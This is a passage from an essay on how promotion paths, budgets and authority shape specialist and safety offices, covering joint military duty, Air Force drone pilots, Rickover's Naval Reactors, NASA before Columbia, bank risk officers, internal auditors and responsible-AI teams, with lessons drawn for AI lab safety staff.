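The Goldwater-Nichols Act, also from 1986, was meant to change officers' careers directly. Joint duty means a post in an organisation that covers several services, such as a regional headquarters or the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Ambitious officers had good reason to avoid these posts, because an Army officer who backed a Navy plan while on joint duty would later go before a promotion board of Army officers. Each service also preferred to keep its best people in its own posts.

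Congress responded by setting promotion targets for officers in joint posts. Officers who serve or have served on the Joint Staff should, as a group, be promoted at least as often as officers of the same rank on their own service's headquarters staff. Officers in most other joint posts should be promoted at least as often as the average for their service and rank. So if the Air Force promotes 60 percent of its eligible majors, it should promote at least 60 percent of its eligible majors from those joint posts.

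Congress told the defence secretary to ensure that the officers sent to joint duty were good enough to be expected to reach those rates. It did not order the boards to promote anyone, so a service could meet the target by sending people who were already likely to rise, even if its boards gave no credit for joint work. To make it harder for boards to punish joint officers, the act also put an officer with joint duty experience on the boards that considered them, let the chairman review the results, and required reports to Congress.

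A separate, more direct rule generally required officers to complete a joint assignment before becoming a brigadier general or the naval equivalent, although the defence secretary could grant waivers. The services used waivers heavily at first, particularly while few senior officers had done a joint tour.

The services only partly met the promotion targets. Officers from the Joint Staff tended to do well, which is unsurprising, since it was the most prestigious joint posting and its chairman had some say over who served there. Promotion rates for officers in other joint posts fell short more often. A service that disliked the rule could miss its targets with little consequence, since it mainly had to explain the miss in a report.

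The best-known complaint is that joint duty became a formality. Once officers needed a joint tour to become generals, those with no interest in the work had to do one between the commands they wanted, and the services had an incentive to keep the tours short. Congress has also reduced the required length several times. Flight training became a formality in the same way, though to a lesser degree, for the middle-aged captains who learned to fly after 1926.

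A general who spent two reluctant years on a joint staff still knows how the other services plan, so the rule can spread knowledge even when officers are only ticking a box. Box-ticking is more of a problem if the aim is to create a group that will argue for joint interests when they conflict with those of its own service, since an officer who is just passing through has little reason to do that. The rule clearly improved the staffing of joint posts. It is much harder to show that the promotion targets changed what the military decided, because the act also gave new powers to the chairman and the regional commanders.

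An AI lab could copy either part of the law by comparing the promotion rate of its safety staff with that of its other researchers each year, or by requiring future research directors to spend time on a safety team. Managers could easily manipulate the comparison by transferring people to safety who were already due for promotion, and the requirement would put some people on safety teams who had no interest in the work. Either measure would still make time on a safety team less risky for an ambitious researcher.

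### Drones without drone generals

The Air Force's drone pilots are the most awkward of these cases for Rosen. When Gates became defence secretary in December 2006, commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted far more aerial surveillance. The military's media service DVIDS reported that in April 2008 he told students at the Air War College that people "stuck in old ways of doing business" had made change "like pulling teeth". He set up a task force to find more surveillance aircraft. *Gates Addresses ISR UAV Difficulties* (2008) reports that he also suggested the Air Force might have to rethink which missions needed certified pilots, since the Army did not require them for a similar drone.

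Three days later Gates said he had meant the bureaucracy of all the services, not just the Air Force, FlightGlobal reported. But within two months he had removed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its top general. The official reason was the mishandling of nuclear weapons, but officers had almost certainly noticed his impatience over drones.

The Air Force measured its drone effort in patrols, each of which kept a drone over an area almost continuously. GAO's *Air Force* (2014) reports one patrol in 2001, 15 in 2007, 28 in 2008, 44 in 2010 and 65 in 2013. Defence Secretary Gates had told the service in 2010 to prepare for 65. He was only partly responsible for the growth, because it began before his speech and battlefield commanders kept asking for more patrols. But when the Air Force tried to refuse requests because it lacked crews, the Joint Staff sometimes overruled it.

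Meanwhile, drone pilots were usually promoted at lower rates than other pilots. GAO looked at 24 promotion boards for major, lieutenant colonel and colonel from 2006 to 2013. Drone pilots had a lower promotion rate than pilots of crewed aircraft on 21 of them, and the lowest rate of any career field on nine. Some of these boards considered fewer than ten drone pilots, so individual results mean little, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unmanned Unmanned Slots*, a study by the Air Force officer Bradley Hoagland found that drone pilots' promotion rate to major had been 13 percent lower than other pilots' over five years.

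Flying drones may not in itself have hurt an officer's chances of promotion. Until 2010 the Air Force staffed its drones entirely with pilots from other aircraft, whose commanders chose which ones to give up. GAO quotes an Air Force document stating that "lower quality pilots are generally sent to RPA squadrons" (RPA, or remotely piloted aircraft, is the service's term for drones). Officers who might have struggled anyway were therefore overrepresented. Drone pilots also had less time for the military schools and advanced degrees that helped officers get promoted. GAO asked the Air Force to analyze whether being a drone pilot had its own effect on promotion, but the service never did.

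A low-status field gets weaker recruits, their weaker records make the field look worse, and commanders become even less willing to send their best people there. The joint duty law was meant to produce the reverse of this cycle. The Air Force tried to break the cycle for drone pilots. From 2008 its civilian secretary told promotion boards to consider the strategic effect of drone pilots' work and not to hold unusual careers against them. In 2010 the service created a separate career field for officers who flew only drones, and in 2011 it permanently moved several hundred experienced pilots into drone work to lead these officers.

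Promotion rates improved, at least in the middle ranks. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) gives these figures for selected promotion boards. "Mobility" covers transport and tanker pilots.

| Promotion to | Year | Drone pilots | Fighter pilots | Bomber pilots | Mobility pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 2014 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 91% |
| Lieutenant colonel | 2017 | 75% | 83% | 78% | 72% |
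| Colonel | 2016 | 20% | 63% | 62% | 52% |

The figure for colonel is one officer out of five, so one more promotion would have doubled it. Air Force officials credited the improvement mostly to the new career field, which they said had brought in more competitive candidates. That is plausible, but the secretary's instructions and the slower growth in patrols after 2013 may also have helped.

The timing counts against the promotion theory. The Air Force was already flying 36 drone patrols in 2009, the year before it created a career field for drone pilots. Carlton Haelig's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* cites that field and the bonuses for pilots who switched to drones as examples of new promotion paths, but more than half of the growth came before the field existed. Orders, money and urgent demand produced a large drone force without any generals who had made a career of flying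 drones.

Rosen could reply that this was wartime innovation, which he never claimed worked the same way as peacetime innovation. Haelig gives a reason to doubt this. Rosen thought wars speed up change partly by killing and replacing officers, and the wars after 2001 killed too few American officers to do that. Haelig places the period between peace and war.

A better defence is that the Air Force gained a capability without giving its drone pilots much influence. Staff posts, which are away from operations, prepare officers for senior command, and some involve writing policy. According to GAO, in 2018 the Air Force had 83 staff posts that required a drone pilot and 330 that required a fighter pilot, or one for every 29 drone pilots and one for every 12 fighter pilots it needed. Air Force officials said there were few posts for drone pilots because the field was new.

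### What the lag cost

The Air Force met its patrol targets partly by using up people and training it would need later. Its standard was 10 pilots for each round-the-clock drone patrol, but GAO found that units usually had between 7 and 8.5, and sometimes only 6. The Air Force moved instructors from training to missions and delayed opening an advanced school. Pilots who had expected to return to their old aircraft after three or four years were still flying drones after six.

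The Air Force also struggled to recruit drone pilots. In the 2013 financial year it wanted 179 new career drone pilots and got 110. Officials told GAO that some in the service looked down on flying from the ground, and that recruits knew little about the work. Money for training was not the obstacle, because the basic course cost about $65,000 per drone pilot, against $557,000 for the equivalent part of ordinary pilot training. General Mark Welsh, the outgoing Air Force chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service had for a time trained 188 drone pilots a year while losing about 240. By the time he spoke, it was training more than 300 a year.

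The shortage lasted well after promotion rates to major and lieutenant colonel had recovered. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), the service had 1,320 drone pilots for 1,652 funded posts in September 2019. That was a gap of 20 percent, down from 22 percent in August 2015. The service was offering bonuses of up to $35,000 a year to pilots who agreed to stay. In the 2019 financial year, 53 percent of eligible career drone pilots accepted, compared with 75 percent of drone pilots who had previously flown crewed aircraft. Some of those who declined may have stayed anyway. The main training unit was also short of instructors and temporarily shortened its courses to cope.

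Poor career prospects were only one cause of stress and dissatisfaction among drone crews. Hardison, Aharoni and colleagues (2017), in *Stress and Dissatisfaction in the Air Force's Remotely Piloted Aircraft Community*, held 28 focus groups with 186 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff. About a third scored in the range for burnout. In written comments, more than three-quarters complained of having too few people for the work, while 34 to 39 percent, depending on the command, raised career advancement and retention. Many also said they valued the mission and their colleagues. Workload seems to have mattered more to them than promotion, though the two are connected, since overworked crews had no time for the courses that led to promotion. Terry, Hardison and colleagues (2018), in *Building a Healthy MQ-1/9 RPA Pilot Community*, linked much of the stress and dissatisfaction to poor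 career planning.

Drone pilots' careers still lag behind those of other pilots. Rio Rosado reported in *Pipeline MQ-9 Pilots step into leadership* that an officer who had flown only drones has now led a squadron that controls missions at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The highest pilot rating requires 15 years of service as a pilot, so officers who had flown only drones could first earn it in 2025 (Nuzzi, 2025, *18X hits major milestone, command pilot rating*).

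Meanwhile, the Air Force has been planning to retire the Reaper, its main armed drone. In September 2026, after heavy losses of the aircraft, Congress was considering a bill to stop the retirement, according to *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (Stassis, 2026). There may be good military reasons to replace an aircraft that enemies can shoot down, but the Reaper's future depends partly on people outside the Air Force, as its growth did.

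### What orders, money, rank and promotion rules can do

Orders from above can work without a promotion path when the result is easy to count. Gates got the drone patrols he ordered, but when Kennedy asked officers to change how they thought about war, he got courses and manuals. A lab's board, or a state legislature writing an AI law, will probably have more success requiring a particular test before every release than telling a company to take safety seriously. The drone case also suggests that the company may meet that requirement by exhausting the people who run the tests.

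Having its own budget protected special operations more than any order could, because the services could no longer quietly underfund it. The commander's four-star rank helped in defending that budget. Rank did much less for the assistant secretary, who had few staff and could not be sure of getting into meetings.

Promotion rules work more slowly and are easier to get around. The joint duty law made the services send better officers to posts they had neglected, but it could not make those officers care about the work. The instructions to Air Force promotion boards may have helped drone pilots reach the middle ranks, where the numbers are now respectable.

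Rosen's theory fails in the drone case as a claim about whether an organisation can build something new. It does better as a claim about who will defend it once the defence secretary has left and the war has ended. Similarly, a lab could build a large safety testing operation under pressure from its chief executive or a regulator and still have nobody from that operation helping to plan its next model.

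## Offices whose job is to say no: naval reactors, NASA, banks and internal audit

Carrier pilots and drone crews gave their services a new way to fight, and everyone could see when they did well. A safety office has more trouble showing its value, because its job is to restrain what other people build or sell. Its best result is an accident that doesn't happen, and nobody can prove that it otherwise would have. The downsides are much easier to see, because a delayed launch or a refused trade upsets colleagues who were counting on it. Safety teams in AI labs are usually in this position, so these offices are a closer comparison for them than carrier pilots are.

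Promotion also works differently in a safety office. An aviator who became an admiral still had good reason to favour aircraft, but a safety reviewer who wants promotion may need the goodwill of the people whose work she reviews. The career path that gives her influence could therefore make her less willing to use it.

### Hyman Rickover and Naval Reactors

Hyman Rickover, a US Navy engineering officer, ran the programme that put nuclear reactors into submarines and ships from the late 1940s until 1982. His organisation, Naval Reactors, developed the reactors as well as setting the rules for running them, so it was never purely a safety office. But it could refuse a design, a contractor's work or an officer, and its safety record is very good. Brandon Williams (2026) reports in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that the programme's vessels have travelled more than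 179 million miles without a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed people or the environment. Williams is a former submarine officer whose agency supports the programme, so he is not a neutral source, but outside investigators have also praised the record.

The Navy could not build a reactor by itself, because a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, controlled reactor development. By early 1949 Rickover had a modest post in each organisation. According to Hewlett and Duncan (1974) in *Nuclear Navy*, a history that Rickover had urged the Commission's historians to write, he headed a section in the Navy's Bureau of Ships and a branch in the Commission's reactor division. Holding both jobs gave him a lot of freedom to act. Charles Yang explains in *Rickover's Lessons* that when the Commission refused him something, he could reply that the Navy considered it a priority,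 and he could tell the Navy the same about the Commission.

Two selection boards nevertheless declined to make Rickover an admiral, which meant he would have to retire in June 1953. TIME's *The Man in Tempo 3* reports that the Navy secretary, the Commission's chairman and Rickover's own superiors had all asked the second board to promote him before it met in July 1952.

Some of the opposition to Rickover was personal. He ridiculed naval traditions and offended senior officers, and Hewlett and Duncan think religious prejudice also played a part. But he and the Navy also disagreed about how careers should work. The Navy rotated officers through many posts to prepare them for general command, and it did not want to depend on one man in any specialty. Rickover thought authority should go to whoever knew the most about the job, and that such people should stay in it. Many officers thought his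 single-mindedness was ideal in a project manager but a reason not to promote him further. Rosen had described the same problem, in which a service regards its specialists as too narrow for high command.

As a compromise, the chief of the Bureau of Ships suggested that Rickover retire as a captain and return to the same job. Rickover refused because he feared a retired captain would not have enough authority over the rest of the Navy once there were many nuclear submarines. He evidently believed rank mattered, despite what he said about competence.

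Congress settled the matter after Rickover's staff briefed Senator Henry Jackson, who took up the case. In February 1953 the Senate Armed Services Committee held up the promotions of 39 other captains while it looked into the selection system. The Navy secretary then ordered a board to retain at least one engineering captain with experience of nuclear propulsion, and gave the next promotion board a similar instruction. The engineering admirals on the July board still refused to choose Rickover, and the line officers, who command ships, had to outvote them.

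This supports Rosen's view that civilians cannot make an officer's colleagues accept him. Hewlett and Duncan report that the fight left Rickover with more independence but also hostility and isolation, and Williams writes that he was "widely despised within the Navy". Rosen's account would not lead one to expect how much influence Rickover still had for almost thirty more years. His rank continued to depend on Congress, and the House Armed Services Committee's *Hyman G. Rickover's Promotion to Admiral* (1973) records a hearing on his last promotion.

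Much of that influence came from Rickover's control over other people's careers. *Passing Rickover's Muster*, a U.S. Naval Institute article by a former deputy manager of Naval Reactors, explains how he got that control. Officers had to train on a reactor on land before they could serve as nuclear officers at sea. Those reactors belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, and Rickover answered to the Commission for their safety, so he could decide who trained on them. Three of his staff interviewed each candidate and wrote separate assessments before Rickover saw the candidate himself. A submariner he rejected could expect never to command a nuclear submarine.

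Many officers objected that an engineer who had never commanded a submarine should not have this power over people who might command one. The Commission and its supporters in Congress protected the interviews, mainly because they were pleased with the safety record.

The article describes one case that comes close to ideal evidence of influence, because it includes a plan, a finding, a changed plan and a witness. The Navy's personnel bureau had chosen the successful commander of a carrier's air group to become second-in-command of the nuclear carrier *Enterprise*. His performance reports were uniformly outstanding, but Rickover's interviewers found him dull, and one of them noticed that he had never qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. Rickover telephoned the head of the bureau and mentioned two recent carrier collisions, and the bureau withdrew the man. The officer who had written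 one of the glowing reports later admitted that he had not thought highly of him.

By the early 1990s, four recent Chiefs of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officers, had served in the nuclear programme. The programme had become the kind of promotion path Rosen described. But as with the carriers, its people reached the top long after it had become powerful, so their promotion cannot have made it powerful.

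President Ronald Reagan wrote the arrangement into an executive order in 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982). One director runs the programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's role. The director serves for eight years, unless the secretaries of both departments agree to shorten or extend the term, and can go directly to either secretary. The director has a say in choosing and training everyone who supervises, operates or maintains the reactors. A naval officer in the post is nominated for four-star admiral, a rank that Congress was still considering for Rickover in 1973, twenty years after he became a rear admiral. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) section keeps the order in force until a new law changes it.

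Naval Reactors had nearly every advantage, including formal authority, its own laboratories, outside sponsors and a leader, Rickover, who stayed for decades. It also produced submarines that the Navy badly wanted, so even admirals who disliked Rickover's standards needed him. Few safety offices have anything comparable to offer.

### NASA's safety staff before the *Columbia* accident

NASA's shuttle safety staff had almost none of these advantages. In January 2003, insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and on 1 February *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

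While *Columbia* was in orbit, a group of engineers asked for pictures of the damage from foam that had hit the shuttle during launch. Shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Safety staff belonged to all the groups that discussed the foam, but the accident investigation board found that they were "largely silent".

Money was a large part of the reason. The shuttle programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from the safety offices at NASA's space centres, so those offices were paid by the people they were supposed to check. The programme manager had overall responsibility for the shuttle's safety but only one person on his safety staff. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters on safety, and before each launch he had to give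 a supposedly independent assessment of work he had done himself. Safety staff could either approve the engineers' work or argue against people who nearly always had more data and analysts.

NASA had been told about this for years, most prominently after the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The presidential commission on that accident recommended a safety office under an associate administrator, one of NASA's most senior officials, with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office and the title within months, but it did not give the associate administrator that authority, and the programmes continued to fund the safety offices at the centres. Congress's auditors criticised the funding in 1990, and a team appointed by NASA found in 1999 that the safety organisation was still not independent enough.

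NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. This gave it formal authority, but a signature provides little check on a launch when the office cannot do its own analysis. Waivers also weakened the written rules. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

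The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that "careers in safety have lost organizational prestige", in a sentence that also mentions the loss of safety staff and the shuttle programme's freedom to decide how much oversight it needed. This fits Rosen's argument about recruitment, but the board gave no figures on promotion or on who chose safety work. Graham Warwick, reporting on the investigation for FlightGlobal, notes that NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent in the 1990s, and the low prestige could easily have been a result of those cuts.

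For comparison, the board studied Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, a Navy programme that began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 and certifies that submarines can keep the sea out. In both, people with no responsibility for cost or schedule control the technical rules. A SUBSAFE manager who wants an exception needs approval from both the organisation that sets the requirements and the one that checks compliance.

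The board's third comparison fits the promotion theory less well. The Aerospace Corporation is a non-profit company that checks the US Air Force's rockets before launch. Its engineers work outside the Air Force, so checking rockets can't lead to promotion within it. Yet the board credited them with greatly reducing engineering errors, and reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for the launches they checked, against 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Differences between the rockets may explain some of that gap. Still, the company had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and its engineers could speak frankly without annoying anyone who decided their promotions.

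The board's main organisational recommendation was an independent engineering authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, have sole power to grant waivers, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. None of these recommendations dealt with promotion. The investigators evidently expected authority and money to matter most, perhaps assuming prestige would follow.

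NASA carried out part of this. BTW Media reports that the agency created independent engineering capacity and changed how it ran flight management meetings. An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next launch. But NASA only had to produce a detailed plan for the new engineering authority by then, so the task group could not have judged how well the authority worked. When *Discovery* flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off a different part of the tank, and NASA stopped flights again for another redesign. One flight is weak evidence of whether safety staff had become more influential, since a strong safety office can also miss a technical problem.

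### Risk officers in American banks

NASA is a single agency with an unusual history, but many banks can be compared with one another because most large ones have a chief risk officer, whose job includes stopping traders and lenders from taking dangerous bets. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, asked whether banks that gave this officer more standing took fewer such bets. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78 percent of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

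The index has six components, drawn from annual reports and other filings for 1994 to 2009. The averages below cover all banks and years.

| Ingredient of the index | Average |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 80.6% of cases |
| The risk officer is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| The risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
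| An independent director on the board's risk committee has financial experience | 30.7% |
| The risk committee meets more often than the average one | 43.9% |

Ellul and Yerramilli combined these into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights the measures so that the score captures as much of their shared variation as possible. The researchers therefore didn't have to decide for themselves how much a place among the top earners should count relative to an experienced director.

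They measured danger mainly by tail risk, a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher than another's had about 5 percent less tail risk the following year. The reduction was about 13 percent when they compared each bank with itself over time, which would mean an average bank losing about 4.1 percent on its worst days instead of 4.7.

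During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored well on risk control beforehand had less tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. In ordinary years, a high score made no difference to share returns. Investors apparently gave banks no credit for good risk control until there was a crisis, and safety offices are usually hard to judge for the same reason.

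The obvious problem is reverse causation, or a common cause. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer who changes nothing. This is a serious worry because banks with high tail risk in 1998, the year of Russia's financial crisis, had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that each bank has a fairly fixed attitude to risk, which shapes both its risk office and its trading.

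Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any attitude that never changes. To deal with attitudes that do change, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for something that would affect a bank's risk office without directly affecting its later risks. They used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size. The results held up, both in this test and in another that allowed for a bank's past risk influencing its present risk management. But banks of similar size may also have similar regulators, customers and fashions, so the method is not conclusive. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both explanations matter and are very hard to separate.

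The evidence that the risk officer's own status matters is weaker than the headline result. When the researchers split the index, the risk officer's relative pay predicted lower tail risk in comparisons between banks, but neither pay nor the quality of board oversight did so on its own in comparisons of the same bank over time. In the crisis years, fewer bad loans and lower tail risk were associated mainly with better board oversight. Some of the pay figures are also estimates, because companies only have to publish the pay of their five best-paid executives. For any risk officer outside that group, the researchers assumed pay just below the fifth executive's. They argue that this makes an effect harder to find, which is probably true.

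It is also unclear which decisions the risk officers changed. Banks with a high index seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities that caused trouble in the crisis, but this result disappeared once the researchers controlled more fully for bank size. An earlier study by Benjamin Keys and colleagues, which they cite, comes closer to actual decisions. It found that borrowers defaulted less often on mortgages from lenders where risk managers' pay made up a larger share of top executives' total pay.

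Later work has done more to extend the index than to establish cause. Ellul and Yerramilli found broadly similar results when they added ten investment banks, including Lehman Brothers. An Auburn University dissertation, *Modeling the Relation of Bank Governance and Risk Management*, replicates earlier research, then uses a much larger set of variables to build a better index. Neither approach measures promotion paths, and a bank can hire a well-paid risk officer from outside while the analysts below have no prospect of ever running anything.

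### Internal audit as a training post

Internal auditors offer a more direct test of how promotion matters. They check a company's accounts and controls from within, and usually report at least partly to the board's audit committee. Some companies staff the department with career auditors, who expect to advance inside it. Others use it as what accountants call a management training ground. *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Joy Chacko, 2020) describes these auditors as joining for a fairly short time, then moving to management jobs elsewhere in the company.

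An ambitious person has a good reason to join an internal audit department that serves as a training ground for managers. The company also gains managers who have seen how its controls fail, much as joint duty gave generals some knowledge of the other services. Managers may also take these auditors more seriously. In one survey of 355 heads of internal audit, respondents thought senior managers were more likely to act on recommendations from training-ground departments than from other audit departments. This is about the clearest support for the promotion theory in any checking role, although the survey measured what heads of audit believe about managers, not what managers did.

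Outside auditors, the independent accountants who certify a company's published accounts, can save work by relying on what the internal auditors have already checked. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) found that outside auditors considered internal auditors less objective, and relied less on their work, when the department was used to train future managers. Those companies also paid higher audit fees. Other accounting research has linked the practice to lower-quality financial reporting. Companies that rotate their auditors may differ from others in ways that also affect their accounts, so the rotation may not be the cause.

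An experiment avoids that problem, though it is somewhat less realistic. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground and Reporting Lines*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case, varying whether the audit department was a training ground for management and whether the auditors reported to management or to the audit committee. When the department was a training ground, auditors who reported to management gave risk assessments closer to what management wanted than those who reported to the committee. Training-ground auditors also made more favourable recommendations about an investment that management preferred.

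Reporting to the audit committee therefore seems to help, but it does not solve the whole problem. Hoos and colleagues were also surprised to find that auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the committee than to management. Perhaps the auditors were franker with managers in private and less willing to embarrass them in front of directors. If so, reporting directly to the board could leave directors with a rosier picture than managers have.

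These results make the survey harder to interpret. Managers may listen to rotating auditors because they expect them to be capable future colleagues, or because those auditors tend to recommend what managers already like. Only the first would be influence, because only then would the auditors change a decision. A company could easily mistake the second for a successful audit department, since everyone would get on well and managers would adopt most of the recommendations.

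Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints a 1979 article in which Rickover argued that people should feel they own their job and will stay in it indefinitely, because someone who treats it as a "stepping stone" will probably neglect the long-term interest. He also wanted an independent source to check his own work. His career shows why such checking is difficult, because a safety chief who stays for decades and controls everyone else's access to the field is very hard to correct when he is wrong.

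Rickover offered ambitious officers a great deal, including command of a nuclear submarine. His nuclear programme differed from an audit department used as a training ground in who controlled the next job. A young officer had to meet Rickover's standards to get ahead, and the admirals who wanted more ships at sea could not easily overrule him. An internal auditor on a two-year rotation may be hoping for a job with the manager whose accounts she is checking.

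## Ethics and safety staff in technology companies: reviews, promotion and reorganisations

Around 2018, large technology companies began hiring people to look for bias, privacy problems and other harms in their AI products, work that the industry calls responsible AI. These employees resemble an AI lab's safety team more closely than bank risk officers or auditors do, because they work among engineers who want to launch a product and they often find reasons not to launch it. Researchers have interviewed many of these employees about how their companies treat the work.

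### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Three of these studies deal directly with careers. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees. All but two led teams or had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role.

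At the meetings of ethics staff that Metcalf and colleagues attended, someone nearly always raised the problem of how to get a measure of ethics into annual personnel reviews. One participant said that the companies rewarded revenue, launches and clicks. In the study by Rakova and colleagues, 11 of the 26 people did their responsible-AI work on top of their official jobs, and one said that many such volunteers could not work out how to present this work in their evaluations. Ali and colleagues add that product staff had their own promotions at stake in meeting launch dates, so they had little reason to stop and look for problems.

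Rosen thought a blocked career path like this would drive able people away, yet the volunteers did the work anyway, like the naval officers in Davis's study. In several cases their employer set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model heading for release. But interviews with people who chose this work cannot show how many others avoided it.

Ethics staff had no authority over products, so they had to persuade people. One of them, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, would find out who on a product team had the most influence and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told engineers that she was there to help them make a better product. That approach works as long as making a product safer also helps to sell it. An intern called James had to look for proof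 that his company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing down its platform, and he never saw anyone find such proof.

Few of these people had a sponsor in Rosen's sense. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Product teams often asked for advice after they had trained a model, when any serious change would mean missing the launch date. Interviewees said that early consultations went better because the product team could still change its design.

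Reorganisations then broke up the relationships that this persuasion depended on. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. Moffett, by contrast, had twelve years in one post to win over the battleship admirals.

Speaking up could also be risky. Dave, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected to become its whistleblower without any protection. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which covers several industries, found that whistleblowing harmed people's career prospects in 43 to 57 percent of cases.

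Interviewees often said that formal authority would help. Those in the study by Ali and colleagues wanted compulsory early reviews and the power to require changes before launch. The few whose companies already sent sensitive products to a review committee mostly approved of this. Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups recommended a veto that nobody could overrule. Interviewees also wanted performance reviews to count their work, but they seem to have seen careers as one problem among several.

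The people who agreed to these interviews may not be typical, and were perhaps unusually frustrated or unusually committed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The studies also record what staff believed about their influence but don't trace particular decisions. Successes are especially easy to miss because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

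Conditions have improved somewhat since then. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They found more dedicated jobs and more routine testing, and some companies had made good documentation part of employees' performance targets. But more than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Some practitioners said colleagues avoided it in favour of work with better resources, which supports Rosen's argument about recruitment. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's problems.

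The review also found that responsible-AI practitioners who had become middle or senior managers often still directed hiring towards products and models. This is some evidence against Rosen's assumption that specialists who reach the top will look after their specialty. The finding rests on only two of the 161 studies, and these managers may have had product targets to meet. It is still a reason to check both whether former safety staff gain power and what they do with it.

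Deng and colleagues also report that practitioners often won support by pointing to regulation, or to customers who wanted to understand how a system reached its decisions. This evidence fits the rival explanations, outside pressure and commercial usefulness, at least as well as it fits the career explanation.

Evidence on people who do safety testing is much more limited. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to make it misbehave. Their average age was 26, and more than half had done the work for less than a year. Ren and colleagues blame organisational resistance and inertia for much of what went wrong, but only about six of the participants worked inside technology companies.

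No published study seems to have asked safety staff at the leading AI labs about their promotion prospects. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with people at these companies, but the interviews were about automating research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a survey in which the companies answer nine questions about their own safety practices, frameworks and teams.

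### The cuts of 2020 to 2023

The best-known departures are those of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team. They worked together on a paper about the harms of large language models, including environmental damage and people's tendency to trust the models too much. Google objected to the paper. Gebru left in December 2020. She says she was fired, while Google said she resigned. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) treats the dispute as an example of what happens when researchers' findings threaten profits.

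"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in 2021 despite Google's objections. Google gave its responsible-AI work more formal status by putting it under a vice-president, Marian Croak, and promised to hire more researchers. But people in the field took the episode as a warning, and many of those Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru's departure as evidence of the risk they ran. Researchers elsewhere thought highly of Gebru and Mitchell, but this evidently did not give them enough standing with Google's managers.

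Twitter's ethics team probably had more influence on a product. Its head, Rumman Chowdhury, had worked on the study by Rakova and colleagues. Users complained in 2020 that Twitter's software for cropping pictures favoured white faces. The team's tests found a modest bias of that kind, and in 2021 Twitter largely stopped cropping pictures automatically on phones. The public complaints came first, so the team was not solely responsible for the change. Any standing the team had with the old management stopped mattering when Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and within days laid off about half the staff, including nearly all of Chowdhury's team.

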